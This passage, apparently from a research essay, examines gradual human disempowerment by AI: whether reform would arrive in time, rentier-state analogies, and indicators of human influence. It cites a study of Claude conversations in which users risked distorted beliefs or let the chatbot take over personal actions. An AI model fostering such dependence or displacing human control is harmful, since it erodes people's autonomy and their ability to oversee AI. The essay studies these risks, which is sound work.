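With a fixed threshold, waiting helps reformers because the event needed to produce a law gets smaller each year. If the threshold rises by 0.5 a year, waiting still helps, but the required event shrinks only half as fast. At 1 a year, waiting no longer helps, and at higher rates the same disaster is more likely to produce a law if it happens early. Among other things, the model leaves out that leverage might fall in jumps, that a backlash could lower the threshold, and that people who get their news from AI systems might stop demanding reform.

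The main evidence that the threshold would rise comes from rentier states. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of a "token tax" on AI, argues that governments must adopt such taxes before they lose the incentive to look after citizens. It overstates the comparison with rentier states by claiming that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. Those two governments share out a lot of oil money but allow citizens little political power, so their countries look more like cases of what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment.

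Norway is a counterexample. It was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a large income from resources. But Norway still needs its citizens' work and taxes. The token tax would itself give a government income that doesn't depend on its citizens, so passing it early may matter less than its terms. For example, a right to a share of the revenue would protect citizens better if a later government could not easily withdraw it.

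Pensioners are another reason to doubt that leverage depends on work. Most have stopped working, yet politicians compete for their votes and hesitate to cut their benefits. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in countries that still need workers, so the example can't show how much influence votes give people when a state needs nobody's labour. Evidence from existing countries can't settle this central disagreement, because all of them still need workers.

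### The case that reform would come in time

People would lose influence permanently only if every warning along the way failed to prompt reform. Slow processes tend to produce sudden events, such as the lead poisoning of refinery workers and the forest fires that come with climate change. Replacing people with AI would cause layoffs, strikes, wrongful decisions and perhaps the decline of whole towns, and each would be another opportunity for reform. Jedlička adds that revolutions and similar upheavals often surprise even the people who take part in them. A long quiet period would therefore not prove that people had accepted their situation.

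Conditions for a focusing event are also better than they were for many slow harms. Many people already worry about AI, so an event would not have to create that concern. Job losses are easier to notice than lead in a child's blood, because people know when they have lost a job and governments publish unemployment figures every month. Workers and benefit claimants can sue over particular decisions, which lets courts establish how an AI system was used.

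Reformers wouldn't need the public to accept the whole theory of gradual disempowerment. New York's commission had a broad mandate, so it investigated far more than the factory fire that led to it. An inquiry into mass layoffs could similarly examine who controls the systems that replaced the workers, and could do so while people still earn most of the economy's income and do most of its spending.

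Countries may also respond differently. Jedlička thinks the European Union's tradition of protecting workers could help it absorb job losses with less conflict than the United States. If some countries limited AI successfully, others could copy them. Kulveit and colleagues fear instead that countries that gave up some of AI's benefits would fall behind, and that power would shift to the places where people had lost the most influence. They therefore think such limits need international agreement.

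The optimistic case is strong for jobs. It is weaker for culture, where people may welcome the change, and for the ways changes in one domain reinforce changes in another, which give people nothing specific to protest against or sue over. Climate change has given reformers many opportunities without producing laws in time, which suggests that having many is not enough. Critics of polluters also kept their votes and jobs as the planet warmed, whereas people would lose leverage as gradual disempowerment progressed. Whether a similar delay would be fatal depends on how quickly that happens, which nobody has measured.

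### Measuring human influence

Kulveit and colleagues propose several indicators. For the economy, they would track labour's share of GDP, AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they suggest tracking the proportion of popular content that people create, and how common and deep relationships with AI are. Their political measures include the complexity of legislation, the role of AI in courts and security forces, and how much democratic procedures still affect what governments do.

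Labour's share of GDP has a long record, but it measures income, not control. Workers could keep their pay while AI systems took over decisions, or lose income for reasons unrelated to AI. The complexity of legislation is an equally rough measure of human control, since people wrote incomprehensible laws long before computers existed.

The meaning of a single measure of influence is also unclear. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes formal authority from effective influence and uses a scale from 0, for no meaningful human agency, to 1. It presents the scale as shorthand and leaves open how influence is distributed. A score of 0.5 could describe a society in which everyone had some influence, or one in which a few people had nearly all of it.

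*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) defines human power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals, and derives measures for individuals and groups. It does not study people's power over one another, which is a large part of politics. A wealthy person with no political rights might score well on such a measure.

Sharma and colleagues have come closest to measuring disempowerment, though only in individuals. They used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that a user might form false beliefs, adopt moral judgements that weren't their own, or let the chatbot take over personal actions. In some cases, users appeared to send romantic messages exactly as Claude had written them. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

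Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in a separate set of conversations that users had given feedback on. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, though different kinds of people may have begun giving feedback. They mostly measured the potential for harm, because they could rarely see what users did afterwards. Their data came from Anthropic, which makes Claude and employed two of the four authors, so outsiders would need the company's cooperation to repeat the study.

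Individual conversations reveal little about who controls an economy or a state, and a rise in worrying conversations would not show that voters had lost influence. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests forecasting from trends and tracking the same systems over time, so that researchers might detect disempowerment before its worst effects. Both methods need a baseline, which researchers studying lead in American children lacked. People still do most of the world's work and make most of its important decisions, so researchers can still record human influence before AI replaces much of it.
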